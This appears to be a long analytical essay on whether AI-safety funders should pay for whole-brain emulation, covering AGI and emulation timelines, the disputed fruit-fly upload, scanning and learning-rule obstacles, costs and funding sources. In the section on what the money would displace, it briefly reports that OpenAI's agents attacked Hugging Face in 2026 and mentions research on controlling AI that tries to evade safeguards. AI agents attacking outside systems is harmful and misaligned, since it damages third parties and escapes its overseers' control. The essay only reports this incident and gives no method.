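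A new method that overtook present AI could also do harm besides making dangerous AI arrive sooner. Most of the research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call concerned present machine learning systems, and some of that work might not apply to an AI with a different design. Governments might also find it harder to enforce a moratorium if the new method needed little computing power, since small experiments are much harder to monitor than large data centres. This possibility makes research on the brain's learning algorithms more dangerous. But Byrnes's research on the brain's drives would be most valuable in this situation, because developers of a brain-like AI would need to know how to give it humane drives.

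Speeding up AGI by even a single day matters more than Binder suggests. He estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would lower existential risk by only 0.03 basis points. Suppose that delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk by one percentage point, because safety researchers would have more time. If AGI arrived 0.8 days sooner, the risk would then rise by about 0.2 basis points, roughly seven times the benefit. The harm and the benefit would be equal if a year's delay lowered the risk by about 0.14 percentage points.

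The $10 million grant, which Binder thinks might be worth making, is less sensitive to this. If the speed-up is proportional to the money, the grant brings AI forward by about 0.08 days, and he estimates that it lowers the risk by 0.015 basis points. The harm would cancel the benefit if a year's delay lowered the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would lower the risk, and it might do harm if it let a less careful developer catch up. But many people in AI safety think more time would help considerably. If they also accept Binder's figures, they should expect the larger grant to do more harm than good, and perhaps the smaller one too.

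The comparison depends on both of Binder's estimates, and either could be far too low. If a grant brought emulation forward by years, or if AGI is a long way off, the benefit could outweigh a few days of spillover. Binder also thinks neuroscience will most likely contribute nothing to AI. His average estimate is above zero only because he allows that he could be wrong.

### Has spillover influenced funders?

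No safety funder appears to have publicly given spillover as its reason for refusing an emulation project. The closest is the personal view of the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender who considers emulation too dangerous to support. Open Philanthropy set the concern aside when it funded Boyden's group in 2016.

Concern about spillover may have influenced funders more in private than in public, because a funder who believed that certain brain research could lead to dangerous AI might not want to say so publicly.

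## Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

A human brain emulation will probably come after AGI. The most detailed recent estimate puts it in the late 2040s at the earliest, while several forecasts put AGI within the next ten years. Emulation has a realistic chance of coming first only if AGI takes until about the middle of the century, which some experts still expect.

### The two sets of dates

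Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s, dates he calls optimistic. They assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's. He allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A 50-year delay would put human emulation close to 2100.

Forecasts for AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, has questions about two levels. "Weakly general" AI is a single system that can pass tests of conversation, language understanding and school mathematics, and play an old video game well. The higher level requires a system to pass a harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, Metaculus listed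 forecasts of August 2028 for the first level and October 2032 for the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), sets a stricter standard for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

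The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated it at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend continued, AI could complete tasks worth a year of human work in the second half of 2028. Such AI would not necessarily be AGI, since METR's tasks mostly involve software. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

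| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| Emulation of an insect-sized brain | Schons | About 2029–2034 |
| General AI that can also assemble a model car | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| Emulation of a mouse brain | Schons | 2030s, or ten years later |
| AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | 2047 |
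| Emulation of a human brain | Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050 |

Schons's schedule would produce, at best, an emulation of an insect or a fish by the time Metaculus expects the higher level of AGI. Even Dalrymple's plan, which assumed unlimited money, aimed for a human emulation before 2040. In the table, only the Forecasting Research Institute's dates overlap with Schons's date for a human brain.

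This overlap is larger than it looks, because the institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 20 per cent chance of emulating a human by 2050 if AGI has not arrived by then. The chance that emulation comes first is about 12 per cent. If AGI is instead 90 per cent likely by 2050, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

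The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. And AI that could do most human cognitive work would probably arrive before AI that met the institute's definition.

### What the first human emulation might lack

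Schons expects researchers to build a human model by combining data from many individuals, so the first emulations would be generic brains without a particular person's memories or personality. A plan to copy trusted safety researchers needs emulations that preserve both.

Binder thinks the model would also be unable to learn. Schons does not say so, and he lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. But the 2025 report's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain leave out long-term changes in synapses, which is some evidence for Binder's reading. If Binder is right, an emulation that could do original research would come later than the late 2040s.

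No existing model is an emulation by the field's own standards. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to have verified wiring, diverse cell types, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting chemical signals, and connections that can grow and disappear. They rated existing models on ten dimensions. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

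### What existing models can do

The leading models each reproduce a few behaviours or the activity of one part of a brain.

| Model | What it reproduces | How researchers tested it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, a roundworm | Basic crawling | Let it control a virtual body that responds to its surroundings; its behaviour is often inaccurate | Learning, and the traits of an individual worm |
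| simZFish, a zebrafish larva | Swimming in response to moving scenery | Ran it in a virtual body and in a swimming robot | Most other behaviour |
| The 2024 Berkeley fly brain | Activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming | Compared its predictions with experiments on real flies | Neuron shapes, most brain chemistry and learning |
| A 2024 model of the fly's visual system | Responses of visual neurons | Compared its predictions with recordings from dozens of experiments | The rest of the brain |
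| A 2020 model of mouse visual cortex | Firing of about 52,000 neurons | Adjusted it to match recordings from living mice | Real wiring, which the modellers had to estimate |

Better tests may soon be possible with a zebrafish larva. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. They have published a benchmark that tests how well models predict the larva's brain activity from its earlier activity. Schons reports that the researchers expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. Modellers could then check whether adding the wiring improves the predictions.

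Nobody had completed a mouse connectome when Binder reviewed the field in 2026. The projects under way aim to map about ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health hopes to have the infrastructure for a full map by 2033.

Recording the activity of a whole mouse brain may be harder than mapping it. Researchers can record about a million of its 70 million neurons at once, and Schons thinks they may not be able to record all of them until late this century, if ever. His date for a mouse emulation therefore depends on a method for working out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

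### The claim that a fly had been uploaded

In March 2026, the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside an animation of its brain. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the Berkeley fly model.
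2. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 simplified neurons.
3. Software reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom".
4. A controller that engineers trained beforehand moves the virtual body. This changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

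The brain model selected the behaviour, but the controllers coordinated the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. According to the critique, a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious and describes the fly as a work in progress.

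An experiment at the University of Washington shows why a walking body is poor evidence of a working brain. Bing Brunton's team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though the nervous system controlling it was modelled on a worm's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suggest testing such systems against a randomly wired network. If random wiring works equally well, the connectome contributes nothing to the behaviour.

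The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to connect the brain model to the body, whereas the critique describes controllers that already existed. The objection holds in either case, because training outside the brain model could explain the walking.

People close to the company also had doubts. Philip Shiu, who built the Berkeley model and now leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.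 The fly demonstration gives little reason to expect this, because it did not solve the problems that make a mouse difficult to emulate.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a wiring map of a male fly that could help with one of the gaps. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Because it includes the nerve cord, modellers could use it to replace some of Eon's ready-made controllers with the fly's own wiring.

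So far, the map has mainly inspired videos of virtual flies playing computer games. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these videos and found that most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single music track and could not play others.

### Why learning is the main obstacle

To find the rules by which a brain learns, researchers would ideally examine the same synapse in detail before and after the animal has some experience. But the methods that show enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. Gentler microscopes can image living brain tissue repeatedly, but their resolution is only about a micrometre, roughly 70 times too coarse for a wiring map, and they reach only about a millimetre deep.

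Binder considers three ways around this. The least promising is to infer the rules from whole-brain scans such as MRI, because many different rules could produce the same blurred picture.

Researchers could also grow neurons in dishes, stimulate one of a known type, wait a set time, then preserve it and measure how its molecules had changed. They could measure each neuron only once, so they would need many to follow a change over hours or days. Binder thinks a million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules, but that the total could exceed 100 million if the rules depend heavily on context. Nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type, and the human brain has hundreds. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain.

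The remaining option is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. In one published example, simulating ten seconds of a single signalling pathway took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. At that rate, an hour of the same pathway would take about 860,000 core-hours, and learning involves many pathways. Better algorithms could reduce this enormously, so simulation is the method that would gain most from advanced AI.

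Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could matter a great deal. Binder notes that antidepressants change how people process emotions, and that some sedatives impair memory. Yet people can lose a large amount of brain tissue and still think and speak. He concludes that an emulation with such errors might seem normal at first and then drift away from the original person, as if it were on a drug. This would be a serious problem for safety researchers, because the judgement of an emulation they had decided to trust might change a few months later.

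A more optimistic commenter on the fly critique argued that simple neuron models with good wiring might be enough, because brains tolerate noise and damage, and individual neurons may be more interchangeable in large brains than in small ones. Another commenter replied that a tiny dose of LSD can change a person's whole state of mind. Random errors in millions of synapses may cancel out, but the same error in all of them does not. The first commenter answered that researchers could detect such an error in a small group of neurons in a dish. That seems right for errors that appear quickly, but a mistake in the learning rules might take weeks to show.

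### Could AI speed up emulation?

AI is already speeding up some of the work. Google's neuron-tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple expects the next gains to come in modelling brain activity from wiring, then in steering microscopes to collect more information from less light. He thinks engineering the microscopes will be harder to automate, and running the factories that make and repair them hardest of all.

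The participants in that discussion saw three main limits: building equipment, running experiments, and working out what a failed model is missing. AI could still help indirectly with the last of these. If a team runs into that problem a few times a week, automating everything else might let it make several attempts a day.

Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole programme, because it has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones and many are limited by chemistry. If half of the roughly 22 years until his date for a human emulation is laboratory work that AI can't shorten, the emulation would not arrive until about 2037, even if AI did everything else instantly. That is five years after Metaculus's date for the higher level of AGI. AI that capable would also already be AGI or close to it, so most of its help would come too late for emulation to arrive first.

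### How long emulation would take after AGI

Binder's schedule assumes that AGI has arrived and that money is plentiful.

| Stage | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3–12 months | Neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers need between two and four batches |
| Tests on mice | 2–4 months | Researchers have to scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's |
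| Human scan | 2–4 months | Technicians have to prepare, image and reconstruct an entire brain |

The stages run mostly one after another, so together they take 7 to 20 months. This roughly matches Binder's overall estimate of six months to more than a year. Testing on monkeys before people would add more time.

Superintelligent AI could choose better experiments and might replace most of them with simulations. But Binder expects researchers to need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results, and greater intelligence does not make neurons mature faster. Preparing a brain would also take at least several weeks, because chemicals need time to soak through the tissue and swell it. If the team missed a protein label at this stage, it could not go back to the same brain to add it.

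The human scan may be the most optimistic part of the schedule. Binder calculates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. These would combine fast optics with a high-resolution method of preparing tissue, a combination nobody has yet demonstrated at this scale. Scanning the brain in four months would take about 48,000 microscopes, and scanning it in two months would take about 96,000. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Binder thinks the instruments are simple enough to mass-produce, but factories would have to build them while researchers were still working on functionalization.

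A better scanning method could shorten the schedule. Binder doubts that even superintelligent AI would find one, because the scan has to collect petabytes of detail from throughout the brain, and he knows of no way to get that much information out of living tissue without damaging it. His argument is reasonable for living people, but it applies less to faster ways of scanning dead tissue. He admits that he has not looked closely at more exotic possibilities such as nanotechnology.

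### Results that would change the expected order

The most informative result from a small animal would be an emulated worm or fly that remembers what the animal learned before the scan and does better than a randomly wired model. Such a result would make Schons's later dates more credible but would not by itself bring human emulation forward by decades.

Reliably predicting neurons' activity from a scan alone would matter more, because researchers would no longer need to record every neuron in a mouse or a person. The biggest change would come from a set of learning rules that correctly predicted how synapses changed in a living animal over several days. In Binder's schedule, researchers work out these rules after AGI, so having them earlier would shorten the wait for emulation and improve its chance of arriving before AGI.

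Developments in AI are more likely than developments in brain research to change which arrives first, but only if AI progress slows drastically. In METR's earlier data, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If progress fell back to that pace, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 2030 instead of 2028, which would make almost no difference to emulation's chances of arriving first. A halt to AI development could give emulation enough time, but if the halt began just before Metaculus's 2032 date, it would have to last about 15 years even on Schons's optimistic schedule.

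## What a programme would cost and what safety money would add

Even if AGI came late enough to leave time for emulation, emulating a human brain would cost far more than safety funders can now afford. They could afford to emulate an insect-sized brain and might contribute to emulating a mouse brain. How much their money would add depends mostly on which part of the work it funded. Governments and companies already spend heavily on mapping brains, but very few people are working out the rules by which neurons learn.

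### What each brain would cost

Schons estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million, the first convincing mouse emulation about $1 billion, and the first human emulation tens of billions. A summary of the 2025 report gives a slightly higher cost for the smallest brain, in the low hundreds of millions. Schons's mouse and human figures, like his dates, are optimistic and assume that the small brain is emulated successfully first. He thinks the real costs could easily be ten times as high.

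The table sets these figures beside his estimates for a wiring map alone, which assume that software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

| Brain | Wiring map alone | Whole emulation | Emulation at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or similar | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars for each further map | $100 million | No estimate |
| Mouse | Low hundreds of millions for the first, tens of millions for later ones | $1 billion | $10 billion |
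| Human | About $100 billion for the first, tens of billions for later ones | Tens of billions | Hundreds of billions |

In the human row, the map costs more than the emulation that depends on it, probably because the two estimates use different prices. For the map, Schons multiplied the mouse cost by a thousand and assumed today's prices for microscopes and storage. For the emulation, he estimated what researchers might pay by the late 2040s. The emulation figure only makes sense if scanning becomes several times cheaper by then.

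In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons calculates that Google's PATHFINDER software speeds up proofreading 84-fold, which would cut that cost to roughly $80–250 million, close to the cost of imaging.

He expects a centre for mapping mouse brains to cost $150–250 million to set up, plus $30–90 million for each brain, so the first brain would cost $180–340 million. He also thinks the average cost per brain could drop below $50 million if the centre mapped several. Even at his lowest estimates, that would take at least eight brains.

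Falling prices give a safety funder a reason to put off buying brain maps. Anyone who paid for a map of a mouse brain in 2023 would have spent billions on proofreading that software may soon do for a small fraction of the price. Money for better methods does not lose its value this way, and Open Philanthropy's gifts to Boyden's group were for methods.

The $100 million for a small brain would pay for the single pipeline Schons wants, which would record the brain activity of many adult insects or young fish and then scan the same brains. The zebrafish project at Harvard, Google and Janelia has spent more than $10 million since 2019 to do this for one larva, though he expects later animals to be much cheaper. With many such datasets, researchers could test which biological details an emulation needs. They would also learn how much data a mouse emulation would need, making the $1 billion estimate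 less of a guess.

### Scanning a human brain

Binder's figures show how much the price of a human scan depends on the type of microscope. For electron microscopy, he starts from a mouse brain that keeps 20 microscopes busy for about four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. Binder puts the total at roughly $100 billion, about the price of 190,000 of the cheapest microscopes. A one-year scan with the most expensive ones would need nearly $2 trillion of equipment.

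He writes as if someone had already scanned a whole mouse brain in this way. His source was probably the Wellcome Trust's projection, in which 20 microscopes would run for five years. When Schons reviewed the field in 2025, the largest piece of rodent brain anyone had imaged was about one cubic millimetre.

For expansion microscopy, Binder starts from LICONN, a recent method that prepares swollen tissue so well that an ordinary light microscope can trace its neurons. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours:

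0.001 mm³ × (8,760 hours in a year ÷ 6.5 hours) ≈ 1.3 mm³ per microscope-year

1.2 million mm³ ÷ 1.3 mm³ ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

Some light-sheet microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, but not in enough detail to trace neurons. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Nobody has built such a system. Existing light-sheet microscopes cost $175,000–250,000 each, so the 16,000 needed to finish in one year would cost $2.8–4 billion. Binder uses the upper figure.

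He also gives a figure of $1–2 billion for the parts alone. He thinks they would cost $50,000–100,000 per microscope if manufacturers bought them in bulk, or $0.8–1.6 billion for all 16,000. This excludes the cost of assembling the microscopes, employing the 1,000–2,000 people who would process the tissue, and buying the chemicals they would use. Elsewhere he gives about $1 billion for a scan lasting three to five years, probably because a slower scan needs fewer microscopes. A four-year scan would need only 4,000, at a cost of up to $1 billion.

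Several other costs could be as large as the microscopes:

- **Protein labels.** A microscope can read about five labels in one pass, so 20 labels would take four passes and raise $4 billion to about $16 billion.
- **Storage.** Even after hundredfold compression, keeping the images for a year would cost about $2.4 billion at cloud prices, or $100–500 million for a project that bought its own hardware.
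- **Learning rules.** A million measurements on neurons grown in dishes would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, which is more than the scan.

Dalrymple's plan relied on slower microscopes and implied about six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times as many as Binder's improved system would need. The $4 billion figure is a price for equipment that engineers have not yet developed.

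### What governments spend

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more neuroscience than any other organisation. Its BRAIN Initiative pays for new tools to study the brain, including connectomics tools. The initiative receives a base budget plus money from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed the yearly amounts in advance. The figures below come from the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by the Society for Neuroscience (SfN). The last row assumes that Congress keeps the base budget the same.

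| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027 | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The Transmitter reported that the rise in 2026 came almost entirely from the Cures Act's schedule, which has ended. According to its article *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the initiative in 2027. The House bill includes no direct Cures Act money, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate had postponed its bills indefinitely by June 2026, according to *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations.

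Congress may still make up the difference. It rejected the Trump administration's request to cut the whole NIH budget by 41 per cent for 2026. But laboratories can't spend the money Congress approves until NIH commits it to them. NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026) found that by July, three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, NIH had committed only about half of its $47.5 billion.

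Most of the BRAIN Initiative's work has little to do with emulation. The closest part is BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete map. NIH lists the programme among the large projects it wants to sustain, but does not give the programme's cost in its budget summary.

### What companies and charities spend

Schons thinks a map of the mouse brain has become much more affordable because of Google's tracing software and the protein barcodes E11 Bio is developing to tell neurons apart. His essay does not give either group's budget. E11 Bio is a focused research organisation, a kind of non-profit that works on one technical problem for about five years with 10 to 30 staff.

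Flourish and Astera Neuro may have the largest private sums, reportedly about $500 million each to study the brain's algorithms. Their findings could help people who are trying to copy a person, though neither group is simply trying to do that. If both spent their money over ten years, their combined spending would be about $100 million a year. Binder thinks emulation itself receives only tens of millions.

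### What the half-billion figure covers

The 2025 report's figure of about $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience worldwide can't be a full count. One US programme, the BRAIN Initiative, averaged about $506 million a year from 2022 to 2025. Even if much of that went to clinical work, the rest of the world would have to spend very little on basic neuroscience for the total to be $0.5 billion.

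Schons says his own higher figure, about $0.8 billion a year, leaves out medical research on the brain. Binder took the $0.5 billion from the 2025 report, but warned in a footnote that the figure had no citation and that Claude considered $2–4 billion more reasonable. Binder puts spending on all neuroscience at about $30 billion a year, most of it for research on diseases.

These estimates differ partly because people disagree about which research is basic. The $0.5 billion figure may cover only a few large programmes. A funder who used it as the world total would overestimate a grant's share of basic neuroscience funding, perhaps by a factor of four to eight.

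### Which total should a funder compare with?

Sceptics say that safety money is small next to science budgets, and that governments will pay for brain maps anyway. Advocates answer that hardly any of those budgets goes to emulation, so a modest grant could transform the field. Both sides can accept the same figures and still disagree about a grant, because sceptics compare it with all science spending and advocates compare it with spending on emulation.

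Suppose a safety funder spent $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year.

| What counts as the field | Spending per year | Increase from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation itself | $20–50 million | 40–100% |
| Emulation, Flourish and Astera Neuro | $120–150 million | 13–17% |
| The BRAIN Initiative in 2026 | $429 million | 5% |
| Basic neuroscience, by the 2025 report's figure | $0.5 billion | 4% |
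| Basic neuroscience, by Claude's estimate | $2–4 billion | 0.5–1% |
| All neuroscience | $30 billion | 0.07% |

The range for emulation itself comes from two of Binder's figures. He says the field probably receives low tens of millions of dollars a year, but his cost-effectiveness estimate assumes $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year.

The same grant could therefore double one field or make no visible difference to another. To choose between these totals, a funder has to ask who would otherwise pay for the work. If there were an 80 per cent chance that NIH would soon pay for a mouse scan anyway, a $100 million grant would add only $20 million of new scanning on average, plus the benefit of having the rest sooner. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that anyone else would pay for experiments on how neurons learn, the same grant would add an average of $90 million of new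 work.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for mouse brain maps, because neuroscientists want them for their own reasons and NIH hopes to be ready to make a complete one by 2033. Cuts to the BRAIN Initiative's budget weaken the argument somewhat, since NIH may now miss that date. But the same cuts would also slow emulation researchers' work, which relies on government-funded microscopes and recordings.

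Federal funding can also recover unexpectedly. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell for two years, then rose by a third in 2026. A philanthropist who replaced lost grants in 2025 might therefore have found Congress paying for the same work a year later.

Advocates have a better case for research that no large programme has taken on. One example is training an AI model to predict neural activity from brain scans, which Schons calls surprisingly underexplored. He suggests taking two samples of about one cubic millimetre from the brain of each of many animals, with neural activity recorded before the tissue is scanned, and reconsidering the plan after the first ten animals. A US project called MICrONS spent $100 million on the first mammalian dataset of this kind. He thinks the price could fall to $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre, in which case the first ten animals would cost $10–100 million.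 A funder could then see whether the method was improving before anyone committed $1 billion to a mouse emulation.

Government research funding also leaves a gap. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) describes a new programme that offers about $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators and gave them 38 days to apply. Zanichelli and colleagues think emulation needs focused research organisations and specialised start-ups with reliable long-term funding, because the necessary tools and datasets are too large for one academic laboratory to build. Schons assumes a cost of $150,000 per person per year, so a staff of 30 would cost $4.5 million a year. A grant of $20 million a year could probably support two such organisations and their equipment.

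But other funders may have ignored some of this work for a good reason. Binder thinks a serious attempt to find the brain's learning rules would be the most valuable investment before AGI but also the least likely to succeed, because it may need AI that is already close to AGI. If he is right, the $90 million of new work in the example might produce very little that lasts. Counting new dollars shows a grant's effect on spending, which is easier to estimate than its effect on the date of the first emulation.

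Researchers are also scarce. If half of a $100 million grant went on staff, it would pay for about 67 people for five years, and a field of fewer than 500 could probably absorb them. A $1 billion grant spent the same way would pay for about 670. That is more people than now work directly on emulation, and most of those hired would need training first.

### Could new wealth from AI pay for it?

Safety philanthropy may soon be much larger. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to go public later that year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to nearly $40 billion annually. Coefficient Giving, which is likely to advise some of these donors, is on track to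 give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

A programme costing $20 million a year would take 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's total for 2026, or about 0.05 per cent of the new giving. Even a human emulation might become affordable. If it cost $30 billion over 15 years, or $2 billion a year, it would take 5 per cent of the new giving.

The forecast is uncertain because it depends on the listings, share prices and the choices of many employees. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation has basically no idea what to expect. Donors may also prefer global health, animal welfare or their local university to AI safety.

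If the money arrives, it will weaken the objection that safety funders can't afford emulation more than the objection that other grants are better. A funder with more to spend can fund less valuable projects, so the bar falls. Binder's $100 million grant scored 0.3 bp/bn, and his verdicts suggest a bar of around 1. If, as a rough rule, tripling the money cuts the value of the last grant funded to a third, safety giving would have to more than triple before this grant qualified. Tripling the 2024 total would take an extra $0.9–1.5 billion a year, or 2–4 per cent of the new money. But the bar would fall more slowly if good safety organisations grew along with their funding, or if new ones appeared.

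The money may also be most plentiful when it is least useful for emulation. If AI keeps improving quickly, Anthropic and OpenAI shares are likely to keep their value, but AGI will probably arrive long before a human emulation. If AI stalls for decades, emulation will have time to catch up, but the shares may be worth far less. A donor who wants to prepare for slow progress would have to sell some shares early and set the money aside.

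### What the money would displace

For now, a safety funder that paid for emulation would have to give up funding other work. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the attack. A $100 million emulation programme would cost nearly as much as three grants the size of Redwood's, or two and a half times as much as Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research.

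These alternatives set a high standard because they address AI systems that already exist. Coefficient Giving has also admitted that it was slow to notice that technical safety work had become more valuable, and said in 2025 that it was still catching up. This suggests that it still had good projects to fund in its main area. It does not prove that each of them would reduce risk more than emulation would, since nobody has published a comparable score for the Redwood grant.

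A donor who would otherwise have paid for neuroscience or longevity research would sacrifice less. They could fund emulation without taking money from AI safety, although the researchers they hired might have worked on something else. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide so much of the field's money that other funders can correct the two organisations' blind spots and make new bets. That is a better argument for a new donor to try emulation than for Coefficient Giving to take money from Redwood.

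A small programme would displace much less. At the lower end of the range, the first ten animals in Schons's proposed experiment would cost $10 million, less than a third of what Redwood received. At the upper end, they would cost nearly three times the Redwood grant, and a safety funder would have good reason to wait until the price fell.

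## Whether emulations would reduce risk once AGI exists

If emulation arrives after AGI, emulated people will be useful only for work that AI can't do and that living people with AI tools can't do more cheaply. Binder estimates that each copied researcher would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, so a workforce of them would probably be too expensive. A few emulations might still be worth having for decisions that people wouldn't leave to an AI, if the emulations were more trustworthy than the AI.

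### What an hour of thought would cost

Binder starts from a fairly detailed model in the 2025 report. The model divides each neuron into five compartments and updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. Emulating a human brain this way would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. An H100, a chip for training and running AI models, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ such calculations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 chips. Moving the data in and out of memory that often would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

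Nearly all of these updates are unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. A program can instead update a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last signal. Binder expects this to make the simulation 10 to 50 times faster. But the program still has to hold data on 170 trillion synapses in memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes, so memory determines how many chips are needed.

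| Binder's case | Synapse data | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete many of the weakest synapses | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most synapses | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

He uses the middle row, with chips at $2 an hour, and thinks early emulations could run at up to about five times human speed:

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 per hour of running time

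$40,000 ÷ 5 = $8,000 per hour of thought

The speed limit exists because all the chips must finish one step before the next begins. Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons. At five times human speed, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals, but at ten times it can last only 10, which is less than the update takes. Doubling the number of chips might make the higher speed possible, but an hour of thought would still cost $8,000.

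A skilled person costs about $200 an hour, 40 times less than an emulation doing the same work. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, which is between half and three-quarters of what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Chip supply is also a limit. The forecast Binder uses puts the world's supply at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and one per cent of that could run 50 emulations. So emulated workers could not replace enough labour to make a ban on AGI easier to keep, which some advocates hope they would do.

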